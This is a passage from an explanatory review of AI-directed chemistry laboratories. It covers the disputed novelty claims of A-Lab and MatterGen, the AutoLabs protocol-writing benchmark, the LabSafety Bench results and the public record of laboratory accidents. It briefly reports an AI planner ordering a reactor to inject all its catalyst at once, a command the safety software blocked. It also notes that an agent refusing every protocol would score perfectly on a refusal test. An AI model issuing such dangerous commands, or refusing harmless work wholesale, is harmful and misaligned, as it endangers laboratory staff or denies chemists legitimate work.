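Many compounds had more than one error, and only CaFe2P2O9, whose yield the closed loop had raised, had none. Other researchers had already reported that compound too.

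The published fit for Ba2ZrSnO6 was poor and left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could account for all the obvious peaks with a mixture of 44% barium stannate, 21% of a known barium compound that contains equal parts tin and zirconium, and leftover tin and zirconium oxides. The known compound has the same proportions of elements as the target, but even if it counts as the target, 21% is well short of the 50% that A-Lab required.

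### Ordered predictions and disordered crystals

The most common error arose before the robots began any experiments. In the Materials Project's structures, each atomic site holds a single element, because the usual calculations cannot put a quarter of a nickel atom and three quarters of a magnesium atom on one site. In real crystals, similar metals often share sites at random. The database can therefore contain an ordered version of a compound that chemists have known for decades in disordered form. A search that checks only whether a structure is missing from the ICSD will list the ordered version as new.

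Mg3NiO4 is the clearest example. It has the structure of rock salt, in which metal and oxygen atoms alternate in all three directions. In the predicted version, nickel sits at the corners of each cubic unit cell and magnesium at the centres of its faces, so layers with equal numbers of nickel and magnesium atoms alternate with layers in which magnesium is the only metal.

That alternation should produce an extra peak. The cube's side is 4.203 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), and the usual laboratory X-rays have a wavelength of 1.541 ångströms. Reflections from planes one cube apart therefore reinforce each other where sin θ = 1.541 / (2 × 4.203) = 0.183, which gives a peak at 2θ = 21.1°. At that angle, the reflection from the layer halfway between is exactly out of step and subtracts from the signal. Some signal remains if the two kinds of layer differ, but it cancels completely if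 nickel and magnesium are mixed at random, because all the layers are then the same on average.

The measured pattern has no peak at 21.1°. The metals were therefore disordered, and the sample belongs to a family of mixed magnesium and nickel oxides that chemists have studied for many years. The size of the unit cell also supports this. Its side is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and in mixtures it changes roughly linearly with the proportion of nickel. The sample's side of 4.203 ångströms corresponds to about 26% nickel, close to the 25% in the recipe.

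A-Lab's team had also noticed the disorder. Where the automated fit was poor and they suspected that different elements shared the same sites in the crystal, they fitted a disordered version of the target instead. Their published structure file for Mg3NiO4 describes one of these disordered versions. This is a sensible way to find out what is in a sample, but it isn't evidence that the sample contains the ordered crystal that was predicted. The autonomous laboratory had also failed to make Mg3NiO4, which formed only after people reground the product by hand and heated it to a higher temperature.

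For other targets, A-Lab's X-ray measurements could not have shown whether the metals were ordered. MgTi2NiO6 has peaks at the same angles and nearly the same heights whether or not its metals are ordered. MgV4Cu3O14 should show an extra peak at 9.3° if its metals are ordered, but A-Lab's scans began at 10°. Five of the targets were ordered versions of lead antimony oxides that chemists had described in the 1980s. In three of these, the metals that would have to be ordered scatter X-rays so similarly that the order would be very hard to detect.

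Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They accepted that it probably made three of the 58 target compounds (about 5%) as predicted, but other groups had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023. These results still give the predictions some support, because the Google DeepMind researchers whose calculations helped to select the targets used a 2021 copy of the ICSD and so could not have copied compounds reported later.

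The critics did not have the original data files for their own fits, so they recovered the measurements by tracing the published plots with software. Because the software could not reliably recognise the dots that marked the data, they added the fitted curve to the plotted difference between fit and data. They say that the resulting data are worse than the originals and that their fits are not definitive. A missing or unexplained peak is still visible in such data, but percentages such as the 44% and 21% above are less certain.

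Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was on neither team, agreed with the diagnosis. She told Chemistry World (2024) that many of A-Lab's products gave identical patterns because they were variants of the same compound with some atoms substituted. She also called the approach very interesting and worth publishing in a leading journal.

### The reply and the correction

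Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab team, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. He conceded that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". He also offered more data, which, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, supported the claim that the products contained the right elements.

The strength of that evidence depends on how the team measured composition. An unreacted mixture of three parts magnesium oxide to one part nickel oxide has the same overall composition as Mg3NiO4. Measuring single grains would be more convincing, as long as each grain is one compound.

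The formal correction came more than two years after the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, this time checking whether any known compound could explain the peaks in place of the target. In 36 of 40 reported successes, they could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target. X-ray diffraction alone was inconclusive for the other four because other known phases have similar patterns. Reviewers for the journal checked the new analysis.

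The team also removed one compound, Zn2Cr3FeO8, which they had mistakenly left in the software's training data. This reduced the reported successes from 41 to 40 and the targets from 58 to 57. They wrote that they had used "new" to mean new to the platform, not necessarily new to science.

The 36 compounds counted in the correction are not the same 36 as in the critics' table. The critics counted targets that made up more than half of the sample, including two that people had finished by hand. The correction excludes those two. Unless the re-analysis changed the estimated amounts, the correction's count includes at least three targets that made up less than half of their samples, since the original 41 included seven of these.

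Since the correction, nobody involved claims that A-Lab found dozens of materials unknown to science, and the corrected article acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of its targets. However, the one-line summary in the PubMed Central copy still credits the laboratory with "41 novel compounds", so someone who reads only that line will see the old claim.

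The two sides still disagree about what counts as making a target. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces the ordered compound or a partially disordered version. Leeman and colleagues reject this in their critique because disorder changes properties such as magnetism and conductivity. The looser rule is fair for testing whether a robot can make a powder with a given composition and general structure. But a disordered product does not confirm the database's stability calculation, which was for the ordered crystal.

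The dispute over individual samples is harder to settle. The critics were writing about the automated fits and had not seen the manual ones, so their objections to particular fits may no longer apply. Neutron diffraction would be a better test for some compounds, because neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei and can sometimes distinguish metals that are hard to tell apart with X-rays. A-Lab makes several grams of each powder, which would normally be enough for such a test, but the correction relies on the original X-ray data.

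### The same dispute without a closed loop

There was a similar argument over MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures with requested properties. In January 2025, its developers reported that it had predicted a new hard compound, TaCr2O6, and that chemists had made a disordered version of it. People also analysed the sample, and MatterGen did not use the results to choose further experiments.

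Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, refined the MatterGen developers' diffraction data again and found that a tantalum chromium oxide from the early 1970s fitted them well. That oxide has equal parts tantalum and chromium and the same crystal structure as the new sample. It was listed in the reference data that the developers had used to check whether MatterGen's predictions were new, and the training data also included three ordered versions of it.

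He traced part of the discrepancy to the developers' model, which set atomic vibration to zero. Vibration weakens the diffraction peaks, and a refinement normally accounts for it. Without it, a fit can match the weaker peaks by lowering the number of heavy atoms in the modeled crystal, in this case tantalum. When vibration was included, tantalum rose from 33% to 43% of the metal atoms, and the share of leftover chromium oxide in the sample rose from 2% to 10%.

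Juelsholt calls the predicted compound identical to the known one, a stronger claim than his own numbers support. A sample with 43% tantalum lies between the predicted compound (33%) and the known one (50%), though closer to the known one. He also had to guess the instrument correction, because the developers had not described it, and he accepts that his estimate of the composition could be wrong. He did not contact the developers before publishing.

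He acknowledges that chemists disagree about whether a new mixing ratio in a known series counts as a new material. He argues that this one does not, because chemists had already mapped the series and the ratio brought no advantage. The known compound is stiffer than the new sample, with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 181 gigapascals compared with 169. He found no other known compounds among MatterGen's public predictions, apart from some iron oxides that its developers had already flagged as probably disordered.

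### One mistake, many samples

At A-Lab, the software's analysis of a sample also determined the next experiment. An estimated yield above 50% ended the search for that target, so a false success kept the laboratory from looking for a better recipe. The software also used a list of 88 reactions it had identified to skip recipes whose outcomes seemed predictable, which cut the number of possible recipes for some targets by up to 80%. If it misidentified an intermediate, it could have skipped a good recipe for a different target because of a reaction that never happened. This is a prediction, since neither the critics nor the builders report such a case.

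Replicates would not have exposed such a mistake, just as they would not expose the coloured by-product in the dye example. The check has to include an explanation that the loop did not consider. Leeman and colleagues recommend testing every claimed new material against the known compounds that could have formed instead. A-Lab's team did this by hand for the correction. Software could do part of it during a campaign by fitting each pattern twice, once with the target and once with only known compounds (including disordered ones), and asking a person to review cases where the two fits are similarly good.

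Closed loops were only partly to blame for the episode. The ordered structures came from a database, people chose the targets, and the journal's reviewers let the claims through. In the MatterGen case, people did the analysis and still called a known type of oxide new. Automation made the error larger because one faulty assumption about order affected two thirds of the claimed successes before an outside chemist saw any of them.

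Outsiders found the problems in A-Lab's results because its team had published a plot and a structure file for every claimed compound. Diffraction data also suit re-analysis because a pattern has many peaks that another chemist can try to explain differently. Many closed loops record much less. For example, nobody can tell from the brightness values in the Ginkgo campaign whether something other than the protein was glowing.

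Checking was also slow. The dispute over 17 days of experiments lasted more than two years. A-Lab now repeats its cycle about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, and an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments. No chemist could refine every pattern by hand at that rate. But a small random sample makes it easy to find an error that affects most of a campaign. If 24 of 36 claimed successes share a fault, an expert who knows what to look for and checks three at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one faulty result.

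## Controlled tests of protocols and safety judgement

Researchers can use controlled tests to look for mistakes before anything reaches the bench, whereas A-Lab's critics could do so only after the robots had finished. They give a model a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with answers that people have already worked out, and score every attempt. The results therefore include the count of failures that builders' reports usually leave out.

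### A thousand written protocols

*AutoLabs* describes a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State. It turns a chemist's description of an experiment into instructions for Big Kahuna, a liquid-handling robot. In its full version, a supervisor agent passes the work to five other agents, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, assign chemicals to vials, plan the heating and stirring, and write out the steps. Code that is mostly rule-based then converts those steps into the robot's file format.

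The team compared 20 configurations, some with one agent and some with several. They ran on GPT-4o, on o3-mini (a "reasoning" model, which works through intermediate steps before answering) or on a mixture of the two. They also differed in whether the agents had calculation tools and in how the agents checked their work. Each configuration attempted each of five experiments ten times, for a total of 1,000 protocols. Whenever an agent asked a question, software told it to use its best judgement and proceed. Both models are now old, so the error rates are out of date, but the comparisons between configurations may still be useful.

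| Experiment | Steps in the reference protocol | Physically run? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Eight calibration samples of naphthalene in methanol | 6 | Yes |
| 2. Electrolyte solutions from three lithium salts | 11 | Yes |
| 3. Imine synthesis with ammonia, heated overnight | 17 | Simulation only |
| 4. Ester synthesis using two sets of vials | 21 | Simulation only |
| 5. Ester synthesis stopped at six different times | 15 | Simulation only |

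The robot therefore prepared samples but carried out none of the three syntheses. In simulation mode, the software works through the protocol while the arms stay still, so a simulated run can show that the robot accepts the commands but not that the chemistry works. The two physical runs apparently used protocols that an expert had helped write.

A press release from PNNL (2026), reprinted by AZoM, makes a stronger claim than the paper. It says that AutoLabs translated the experiments successfully "in every instance", but the paper reports "occasional issues" with loading the files for Experiment 5, and a file can load without error and still contain the wrong amounts. The 2025 preprint of *AutoLabs* claimed "near-expert" accuracy, while the journal version says more cautiously that the protocols approach those written by experts.

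### What the scores measure

The team wrote a reference protocol for each experiment by hand, and software matched the agents' steps against it. The main score for the steps, F1, combines the share of the agent's steps that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's steps that the agent included. If the reference has 17 steps and the agent writes 18, of which 14 match, F1 is 2 × 14 / (17 + 18) = 0.80.

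A separate score covers the amount of each chemical in each vial:

nRMSE = √(average of (agent's amount − reference amount)²) / (largest reference amount − smallest)

In Experiment 2, where each vial holds 500 microlitres, a score of 0.03 corresponds to a typical error of about 15 microlitres.

The best average nRMSE, about 0.03, came from a configuration with several agents, and the best average F1, about 0.87, came from one with a single agent. Both configurations used o3-mini, tools and a checklist. The choice of model mattered most. Switching a single agent from GPT-4o to o3-mini reduced the error in amounts by 75%, and using several o3-mini agents increased the reduction to 83%. Most of the 83% reduction therefore came from changing the model, although the paper presents it as evidence that laboratories need several agents.

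In Experiment 2, GPT-4o treated a stock solution of 1% ethylene carbonate as if it were the pure chemical. The chemist wanted a concentration of up to 1% in each vial. To reach 0.4%, a 500-microlitre vial needs 2 microlitres of pure ethylene carbonate, or 200 microlitres of the stock. An agent that makes this mistake adds only 2 microlitres of stock, so the result is a hundred times too dilute.

A protocol with serious errors can still get a high F1 score. F1 doesn't take the numbers in a protocol into account, so one that heats a reaction to 800 °C instead of 80 °C can still score 1.0 (the team measured errors in settings separately). F1 also gives every step the same weight, so a protocol for Experiment 4 that omits only the cooling step before sampling scores 0.98.

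The score for amounts has a similar weakness because large amounts outweigh small ones. Suppose an agent doubles the naphthalene in every vial of Experiment 1 but gets the methanol right. With solids in milligrams and liquids in microlitres, as AutoLabs requires, the nRMSE would be about 0.002, far better than the best average. Yet an instrument calibrated with those samples would then report half the true concentration in every measurement.

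The agents were also poor at supplying steps that the chemist hadn't stated. About half the time, they left out the step of cooling the plate to 25 °C after heating if the description didn't mention it, but they almost never missed it if the description did. The expert who tested the system concluded that its reliability depends heavily on how detailed the request is.

### Guided and unguided checks

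AutoLabs can check a protocol before anyone sees it. In a guided check, the model works through seven points, including units, waiting times, plate layouts and solvent volumes. In an unguided check, o3-mini receives the protocol and the whole conversation and looks for any mistake. It can revise the protocol up to five times. Gihan Panapitiya, the paper's lead author, told R&D World that the process can repeat until the system is confident that no errors remain.

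Guided checks corrected the steps better than unguided checks did, but were worse at correcting the amounts. Compared with versions that had neither tools nor checks, unguided checking reduced the error in amounts by 37% for a single GPT-4o agent and by more than half for the other types of agent. But it lowered F1, mainly because o3-mini split the addition of water into several steps. The vials may still end up with the right amount of water, but the extra steps waste time.

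This suggests using a checklist for known mistakes and an open-ended review for calculations. However, unguided checks always used o3-mini, while guided checks apparently used whichever model the configuration ran on, so some of the difference may reflect a better model rather than a better way of checking.

### Retrieval as a mixed blessing

The team also tried retrieval, which here meant finding validated procedures from three similar experiments and adding them to the model's prompt. Retrieval raised F1 by 0.044 on average in a configuration with several agents but no tools or checks. In one that also had tools and guided checks, it lowered F1 by 0.024 and increased the error in amounts by 0.028.

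*AutoLabs* suggests that the retrieved text sometimes introduced noise or conflicting instructions, which would fit the pattern. Old procedures can remind an agent without a checklist of steps it has forgotten. An agent with a checklist has less to gain from them and can still copy something unsuitable. An old procedure for a 1-millilitre reaction, for example, may list every step that a 2-millilitre reaction needs but give the wrong volume for each. The team didn't test this explanation, though, and differences this small between two configurations could be partly chance.

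In *LabSafety Bench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested models on laboratory safety questions. Most of the models, including GPT-4o, became less accurate when given passages from official safety guidance. The researchers think the passages, though correct, distracted the models from details in the questions. Giving an agent a safety manual may therefore not make its answers safer.

### When the checker shares the writer's mistake

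A model that reviews its own protocol can easily repeat its mistakes. If it treats a 1% stock solution as pure when writing the protocol, it will probably do the same when checking the calculation. It may also lack the same information both times. PNNL's prompts, for instance, left out suitable ranges for some shaker speeds and temperatures, and rereading the protocol won't supply them. An unguided checker is also given the earlier conversation, so a plausible but wrong explanation in it could mislead the checker.

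Checking catches far fewer errors when the checker shares the writer's misunderstandings. Suppose 10% of protocols contain an error and the checker misses one error in five. If its misses are independent of the writer's mistakes, 2% of protocols still contain an error after checking. But if half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares and never notices, and it misses one in five of the rest, 6% of protocols still contain an error.

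*AutoLabs* offers some evidence on whether a different model does better as a checker. Unguided checks by o3-mini reduced the errors in amounts in protocols written by GPT-4o. But the errors also fell by more than half when o3-mini checked its own protocols, so a second look by the same model is worthwhile. Using the stronger model to write the protocols also seems better than using it only to check them. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini in a single agent cut the error by 75%, compared with 37% when o3-mini only checked GPT-4o's work (with tools added as well).

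The team didn't run an unguided check with GPT-4o, so its results can't separate the benefit of independence from the benefit of a stronger checker. To separate them, researchers could have two equally capable models each write protocols and check both sets. If each model misses more of its own errors than of the other's, independence matters.

A person is a more independent checker than another language model, but people also miss errors. An expert on the robot improved most of the protocols by answering AutoLabs's questions and correcting its mistakes, but she overlooked missing stirring commands, caps assigned to the wrong plate and a needless delay. When three data scientists and software engineers with little chemistry knowledge answered the system's questions, their protocols for the easy and moderately difficult experiments were less accurate than the ones AutoLabs produced on its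 own judgement.

A check that doesn't depend on anyone's understanding can catch some of these errors. After one of the two faulty plates, for example, staff corrected the rules in Ginkgo's validation software so that it could block overfilled wells. AutoLabs relies mainly on written instructions to keep its agents within the robot's limits, and the paper acknowledges that these don't guarantee compliance.

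### Questions about laboratory hazards

A protocol that matches its reference perfectly can still be dangerous. LabSafety Bench tests whether models recognise hazards in biology, chemistry and physics laboratories. Its four-option multiple-choice questions cover subjects such as waste disposal, protective equipment and emergencies. In its open-ended tasks, which describe 404 laboratory scenarios, the model must list the hazards or predict the consequences of an unsafe action.

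Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models from around the end of 2024, so the best scores shouldn't be read as estimates for current models.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Best score at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text only | 632 | 86.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Multiple choice with an image | 133 | 85.0% (GPT-4o) |
| List the hazards in a scenario | 1,616 | 67.9% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Predict the consequence of an unsafe action | 1,512 | 85.9% (DeepSeek-R1) |

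Models did worst at listing hazards. On average, they identified 70% of the expected points about common hazards but only 53% of those about improper operation. In a scenario where students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers, GPT-4o warned repeatedly about fire but missed the risks of burns and of breathing the vapour.

Long lists have an advantage in this test because a model's score is the share of the expected hazards that it mentions, with no penalty for false alarms. GPT-4o-mini came first partly because it wrote more. When Zhou and colleagues limited every model to the same number of hazards, GPT-4o beat it.

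Some answers also depend on the question writers' priorities. One question shows a hot-surface sign and asks which practice is most important. GPT-4o chose insulating gloves, but the official answer was to keep flammable materials away. A careful chemist could defend either answer. Zhou and colleagues call wrong priorities the most common problem across the models, so some of the counted errors may be disagreements like this one.

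GPT-4o may have had another advantage because the team used it to draft the text questions and scenarios, which experts then checked. But the evidence for such an advantage is weak. On the image questions, most models did about equally well whether the question came from a university safety course or from the team.

Fifty students and researchers with laboratory experience each answered 25 multiple-choice questions and averaged 65.5%. The best scored 83%, about the same as GPT-4o. This comparison may understate human ability, because the participants had to answer from memory and only two had finished a doctorate. In a laboratory, they could look up the procedure or ask someone. They did not attempt the open-ended scenarios, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 67.9% at listing hazards.

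These old results still influence laboratory design. *Safe-SDL* (2026) uses them to argue for safety checks outside the model. That argument would still hold if new models scored much higher, because even a model that answers 99% of the questions correctly would sometimes send a dangerous command.

### Refusing or repairing a dangerous protocol

A model can identify a procedure as dangerous and still write instructions for it. Neither *AutoLabs* nor LabSafety Bench tests whether an agent would refuse to do so. AutoLabs's seven guided checks don't cover whether the experiment is safe, and neither do the team's scores.

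Experiment 3, for example, involves heating concentrated ammonia solution to 60 °C overnight. Ammonia escapes easily from warm water, so it could build up pressure in a sealed vial or leak from an open one. The experiment may be safe with the right vial and ventilation, but an agent would get the same score whether it asked about them or ignored the problem.

Newer benchmarks come closer to testing what an agent would do. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tests, from an operator's point of view, whether models can identify hazards and choose safe actions at several levels of risk. It also notes that laboratory hazards can be hard to see, as with transparent glassware. *Labference* (2026) examines the link between reasoning and action in robotic laboratories, and *BEAKER* (2026) covers models that direct self-driving chemistry laboratories. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) examines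 whether a model remains safe when developers build it into a scientific agent.

A good test of refusal needs harmless protocols as well as dangerous ones, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score. A test of repair also needs someone to check that the repaired experiment still answers the chemist's question. In Experiment 3, diluting all the ammonia to 1 mole per litre would reduce the risk but make the experiment useless, because the chemist wanted to compare 3, 9 and 12 moles per litre.

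### Language models against optimisers

AutoLabs writes protocols for experiments that a person has already chosen, so its scores don't measure whether a language model chooses experiments better than an optimiser does. The best direct comparisons, by Akke and colleagues and others, used replayed datasets, and neither method won consistently. These tests can favour language models, because a model may have read the published results during training, whereas a standard Bayesian optimiser starts without them.

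New experiments avoid this problem, but they often combine the two methods. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* describes Chemma, a language model trained on 1.28 million questions and answers about reactions. Chemma, chemists and Bayesian optimisation together found a suitable ligand and solvent for a previously unreported reaction within 15 runs, with a yield of 67%. The review warns against crediting the language model alone with what a combined system achieves.

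As with the Ginkgo campaign, the laboratory would have to run a matching search with the optimiser alone to find out what the language model adds. It would have to repeat both searches several times, since either method can find a good recipe early by luck. It should also use a reaction whose results nobody has published.

### Between the test and the laboratory

A written scenario describes much of what would have to be noticed in a laboratory. One LabSafety Bench scenario states that a researcher tears a glove on a sharp instrument while handling bacteria. The model only has to work out why this is dangerous, but in a laboratory someone or something has to see the tear first.

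The model can also rely on the description in the test being true. In the scenario with ethanol and toluene, for example, the laboratory is ventilated, as described. In a real laboratory, the fan may have stopped while the control panel still shows it running. A model that gets every test question right could then make a dangerous decision based on the false reading.

Benchmarks also normally give a model as long as it needs, but when the protein solution foamed at Genentech, every retry made the foam worse. A correct diagnosis after the fifth retry would have earned full marks on a written test, but it would have been too late to save the sample in the well.

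Benchmarks also need known answers, but experiments often have several good ones, and a new experiment may have no reference at all. In Experiment 3, AutoLabs's agents usually added the water and ammonia last, while the reference sequence had them first, and both orders are valid. When the team changed the reference to match the agents' order, the average agreement between the two sequences rose from 0.61 to 0.93, although the agents' protocols hadn't changed.

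Dangerous situations are also much rarer in a laboratory than in a safety test, where nearly every scenario contains a hazard. Suppose one step in 1,000 is dangerous, and a model flags 90% of dangerous steps and 5% of safe ones. In 10,000 steps, it would correctly flag 9 of the 10 dangerous steps and wrongly flag about 500 safe ones. Fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. A test that doesn't penalise false alarms would not show this problem.

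Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Molecular LLM Agents* that an error that would only lower a benchmark score can carry through into a physical experiment in a laboratory. Tests could come closer to laboratory conditions by running the agent's protocols on real equipment with harmless liquids, then introducing faults such as a mislabelled bottle or a temperature sensor that reads 10 °C too low. The agent would have to notice the fault during the run, and an instrument that it cannot access could record what happened in each vial.

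## What is known about accidents, intrusion and misuse

There is little public record of accidents in AI-directed laboratories. *Safe-SDL* contains one of the few lists, which includes reactions that overheated, robots that collided, misidentified materials that led to incompatible mixtures, and biological experiments that lost containment. It calls these incidents documented but gives no laboratory, date or injury for any of them, and it leaves results from real deployments to a later version. The list is a useful guide to what engineers worry about, but nobody can calculate an accident rate from it.

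### The few cases with details

*Safe-SDL* describes a near miss in which an AI planner ordered a reactor to inject all of its catalyst at once to finish the reaction quickly. A digital twin predicted that the temperature would spike to 300 °C, more than the cooling system could handle. The safety software rejected the command, the planner proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the reaction stayed within its limits. But the account gives no date, laboratory name or raw measurements, so it may be closer to a worked example than to a report of a real event.

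The same paper describes a failure that was not stopped in time. An AI-directed synthesis made the intended product along with a by-product of the same mass. Mass spectrometry identifies molecules by their mass, so it could not distinguish the two, and the system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. The harm was a wasted synthesis, and the remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance, which is sensitive to how atoms are connected. A chemist who had only the mass spectrum could easily have made the same mistake.

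The failures the builders reported were also mild. The foam at Genentech and the overfilled wells at Ginkgo put samples and data at risk, but neither account mentions an injury.

A better-documented accident involved ordinary automation. On 6 November 2019, a microwave that heats samples in acid caught fire at Idaho National Laboratory while it was processing soil. *Microwave Fire Lessons Learned* (Fox, 2019) records that the instrument was programmed to heat to 170 °C over 30 minutes and hold that temperature for another 30. It measured temperature with a probe in one reference vessel. After the fire, staff sent the microwave's memory card to the manufacturer to recover the record of the run.

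Berkeley Lab's *Chemical Safety Alerts* list a fire in an analytical microwave that started because someone used a temperature probe from a previous model of the instrument. This may be the Idaho fire, but the alert's title doesn't name the site. A heater that relies on the wrong sensor can start a fire without any AI involved, and an AI agent relying on that sensor would be no safer.

### Why so few accidents are on record

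Laboratories have no general duty to report accidents involving AI agents to a public register. *Safe-SDL* proposes an international reporting system like those in aviation and nuclear power, but it remains a proposal. In the United States, employers must report deaths and serious injuries to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), whatever caused them. This requirement doesn't cover a ruined plate or a reaction that someone cooled in time.

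The figures for robots in general show the effect of such a threshold. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) found 43 robot accidents in OSHA's records since 1984, 29 of them fatal. It is unlikely that two thirds of all robot accidents kill someone, so the milder ones are probably missing from the records.

Chemists also leave many ordinary accidents unreported. Jones, Weiland and colleagues (2023), in *Insights from a laboratory fire*, call fires in chemical laboratories "relatively common yet underreported". The Mancunion (2023), a student newspaper, cites a review in which 25–38% of laboratory staff had been involved in an accident or injury that they did not report to a supervisor. In an informal poll at UC Riverside (2025), 40% of respondents said that in the past year someone in their laboratory had muted a fume hood alarm that went off. These sources are weak but consistent. Small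 spills are even less likely to be reported when a robot is doing the work instead of a student.

There are also few AI-directed laboratories, and most of their chemistry has been mild. Ginkgo's reactions were tiny drops of mostly water, salts and protein, and AutoLabs's robot only prepared samples. Their records provide little evidence about laboratories that handle flammable solvents or high pressures. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) argues that safeguards become essential as self-driving laboratories take on a wider range of chemical processes.

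A record without accidents at a small number of laboratories would prove little, even if every accident were made public. Suppose 30 laboratories each average one serious accident every ten years. Together they would average three a year, but by chance they would have none in about one year out of twenty. If they reported only half of their accidents, they could average six a year and still report none in about one year out of twenty.

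### Heat

Some reactions release heat, which makes them go faster. As a rule of thumb, the rate doubles with every 10 °C, but a cooling jacket removes heat only in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and the coolant. Suppose the coolant is at 20 °C and the reactor is at 60 °C, where the reaction releases 100 watts and the jacket removes 100. At 70 °C, the reaction releases 200 watts and the jacket removes 125. At 80 °C, the figures are 400 and 150. The temperature therefore climbs faster and faster until the ingredients run out or the vessel fails. Chemists call this thermal runaway. Adding one ingredient slowly helps prevent it, provided that each portion reacts before much more goes in.

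Vessel size also matters. A flask ten times as wide as another of the same shape holds a thousand times as much liquid but has only a hundred times as much surface to lose heat through. A mixture that is harmless in a small well can therefore overheat and react uncontrollably in a larger vessel, so success in a plate is poor evidence that a scaled-up version is safe.

A chemist at the bench might notice sudden bubbling, vapour or a temperature rising faster than usual, and stop adding the reagent. Software can detect only what the installed sensors measure. If it checks the temperature once a minute, a reaction that takes 40 seconds to run away can begin and end between readings.

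### Incompatible reagents

A mislabelled bottle, an outdated inventory or a mistake in a written procedure can lead to the wrong mixture. Texas Tech University's *Oversight In Transcription Of Written Procedures Causes Explosion* (2016) describes a student who recreated a published synthesis but left out a step. The mixture formed an explosive compound, which went off as the student collected it. The student, who was wearing protective equipment and was not alone, had superficial injuries.

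A language model that turns a paper into a protocol could make the same kind of error. AutoLabs's agents, for example, often left out a cooling step that the request didn't mention. The robot may not flag any of the remaining steps, because each one is a permitted transfer of a permitted liquid.

People at the bench can notice an unexpected smell, fumes, a change of colour or a label that doesn't match the protocol, though the Texas Tech accident shows that they don't always notice in time. A table of incompatible chemicals would help with known combinations, but only if the inventory correctly lists what each bottle contains. In the synthesis with the unexpected by-product, the software's record of the vial's contents was wrong before the next reagent went in.

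### Pressure

A reaction that produces gas can burst a sealed vessel. The University of Akron reported an explosion in a closed system that a researcher had built from glassware not rated for high pressure. The researcher's notes on two earlier attempts did not record the glassware or the amounts of starting material, so a colleague reading them could not have spotted the problem. A loop that logs every setting would have recorded the amounts, but the type of glassware only if someone had entered it.

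An experienced colleague might notice an unsuitable vessel before the reaction starts, or hear gas escaping from a joint, but other faults are invisible. UC Davis' *Lessons Learned* describes a small pressure vessel that several researchers used routinely until metal fatigue caused it to fail and throw its contents into the fume hood. Software limits don't protect against this kind of damage unless they account for wear. If fatigue has reduced a vessel's strength to 60% of its rating, a rule that allows 80% of the rated bursting pressure will permit a run that breaks it. Laboratories therefore still need to inspect vessels regularly, even if they automate everything else.

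### Collisions, spills and contamination

Robots can hit equipment, each other or people. Enclosures reduce the danger to people. Each robot arm in Ginkgo's laboratory stands inside a glass case, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026). But *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) points out that people still have to set up, supervise and frequently intervene in automated systems, which exposes them to the hazards inside.

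Industrial accidents suggest that robots are more dangerous when people intervene than when they run undisturbed. *Robot Accident Investigation* cites a study of 25 severe accidents with robots and similar machines between 1989 and 2006. Only about 20% happened during undisturbed automated runs, and many happened while people were fixing a problem. Factory robots are often bigger and faster than laboratory ones, so the percentage may be different in laboratories. Even so, a loop that runs smoothly for a week before someone has to reach inside could have a low accident rate per hour but a high rate per intervention.

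Mobile robots carry samples between instruments without a glass case around them, and can work for eight days with few interruptions. Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *PREVENT* that these robots generally operate as though everything is going to plan. A laser scanner stops them from hitting a person or a bench, but it does not detect a vial, a contaminated glove or a puddle on the floor. A robot that drops a vial may therefore continue without detecting the loss, even though a person in the room would hear the glass break.

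*PREVENT* adds cameras and a gas sensor to a mobile robot. The robot checks the floor 0.7 metres ahead and the air within about a metre, and it inspects a rack before picking it up. If it finds a hazard, it stops, sends a person a picture and waits for permission to continue. Veeramani and colleagues report no missed hazards and no false alarms in staged scenarios, but they chose the scenarios themselves, and an unfamiliar hazard may not resemble any of them. If the robot finds a spill at night, it may also have to wait until morning for a response while the spill continues to evaporate.

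Contamination is often harder to notice. A drip from a pipette can carry material from one well to the next, and a dirty stock bottle can affect every later experiment that uses it. A technician might see the drip or notice that a clear solution has turned cloudy. An instruction such as "maintain sterile technique" covers many habits, including how to clean a surface and handle a tool, and *Safe-SDL* notes that someone has to spell these out for a robot. In most laboratories a lapse produces bad data, but if the material is infectious, it could also infect someone.

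### When nobody is there at night

The University of Minnesota's *Unattended Operations* says that a power cut or a detached cooling hose is no more likely at night but can do more damage. It advises researchers to plan for the loss of power, gas, compressed air and water before they leave. Caltech's *Guidance for Unattended Experiments* tells them to watch an experiment long enough to see that everything works, and not to leave it unattended if it is the first scale-up of a procedure. That advice is hard to follow in a closed loop, which may select conditions overnight that nobody has observed.

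Two accidents at the University of Delaware show how much a person's presence can matter. The university's *Incident Involving Unattended Reaction* describes a reaction that exploded overnight in a fume hood and set fire to other material there, including a stored solvent. Three sprinklers ran for about two and a half hours, and both the fire and the water did extensive damage. The researcher had reportedly done the reaction before in the same apparatus, but the university later found that the reaction needed a high-pressure reactor.

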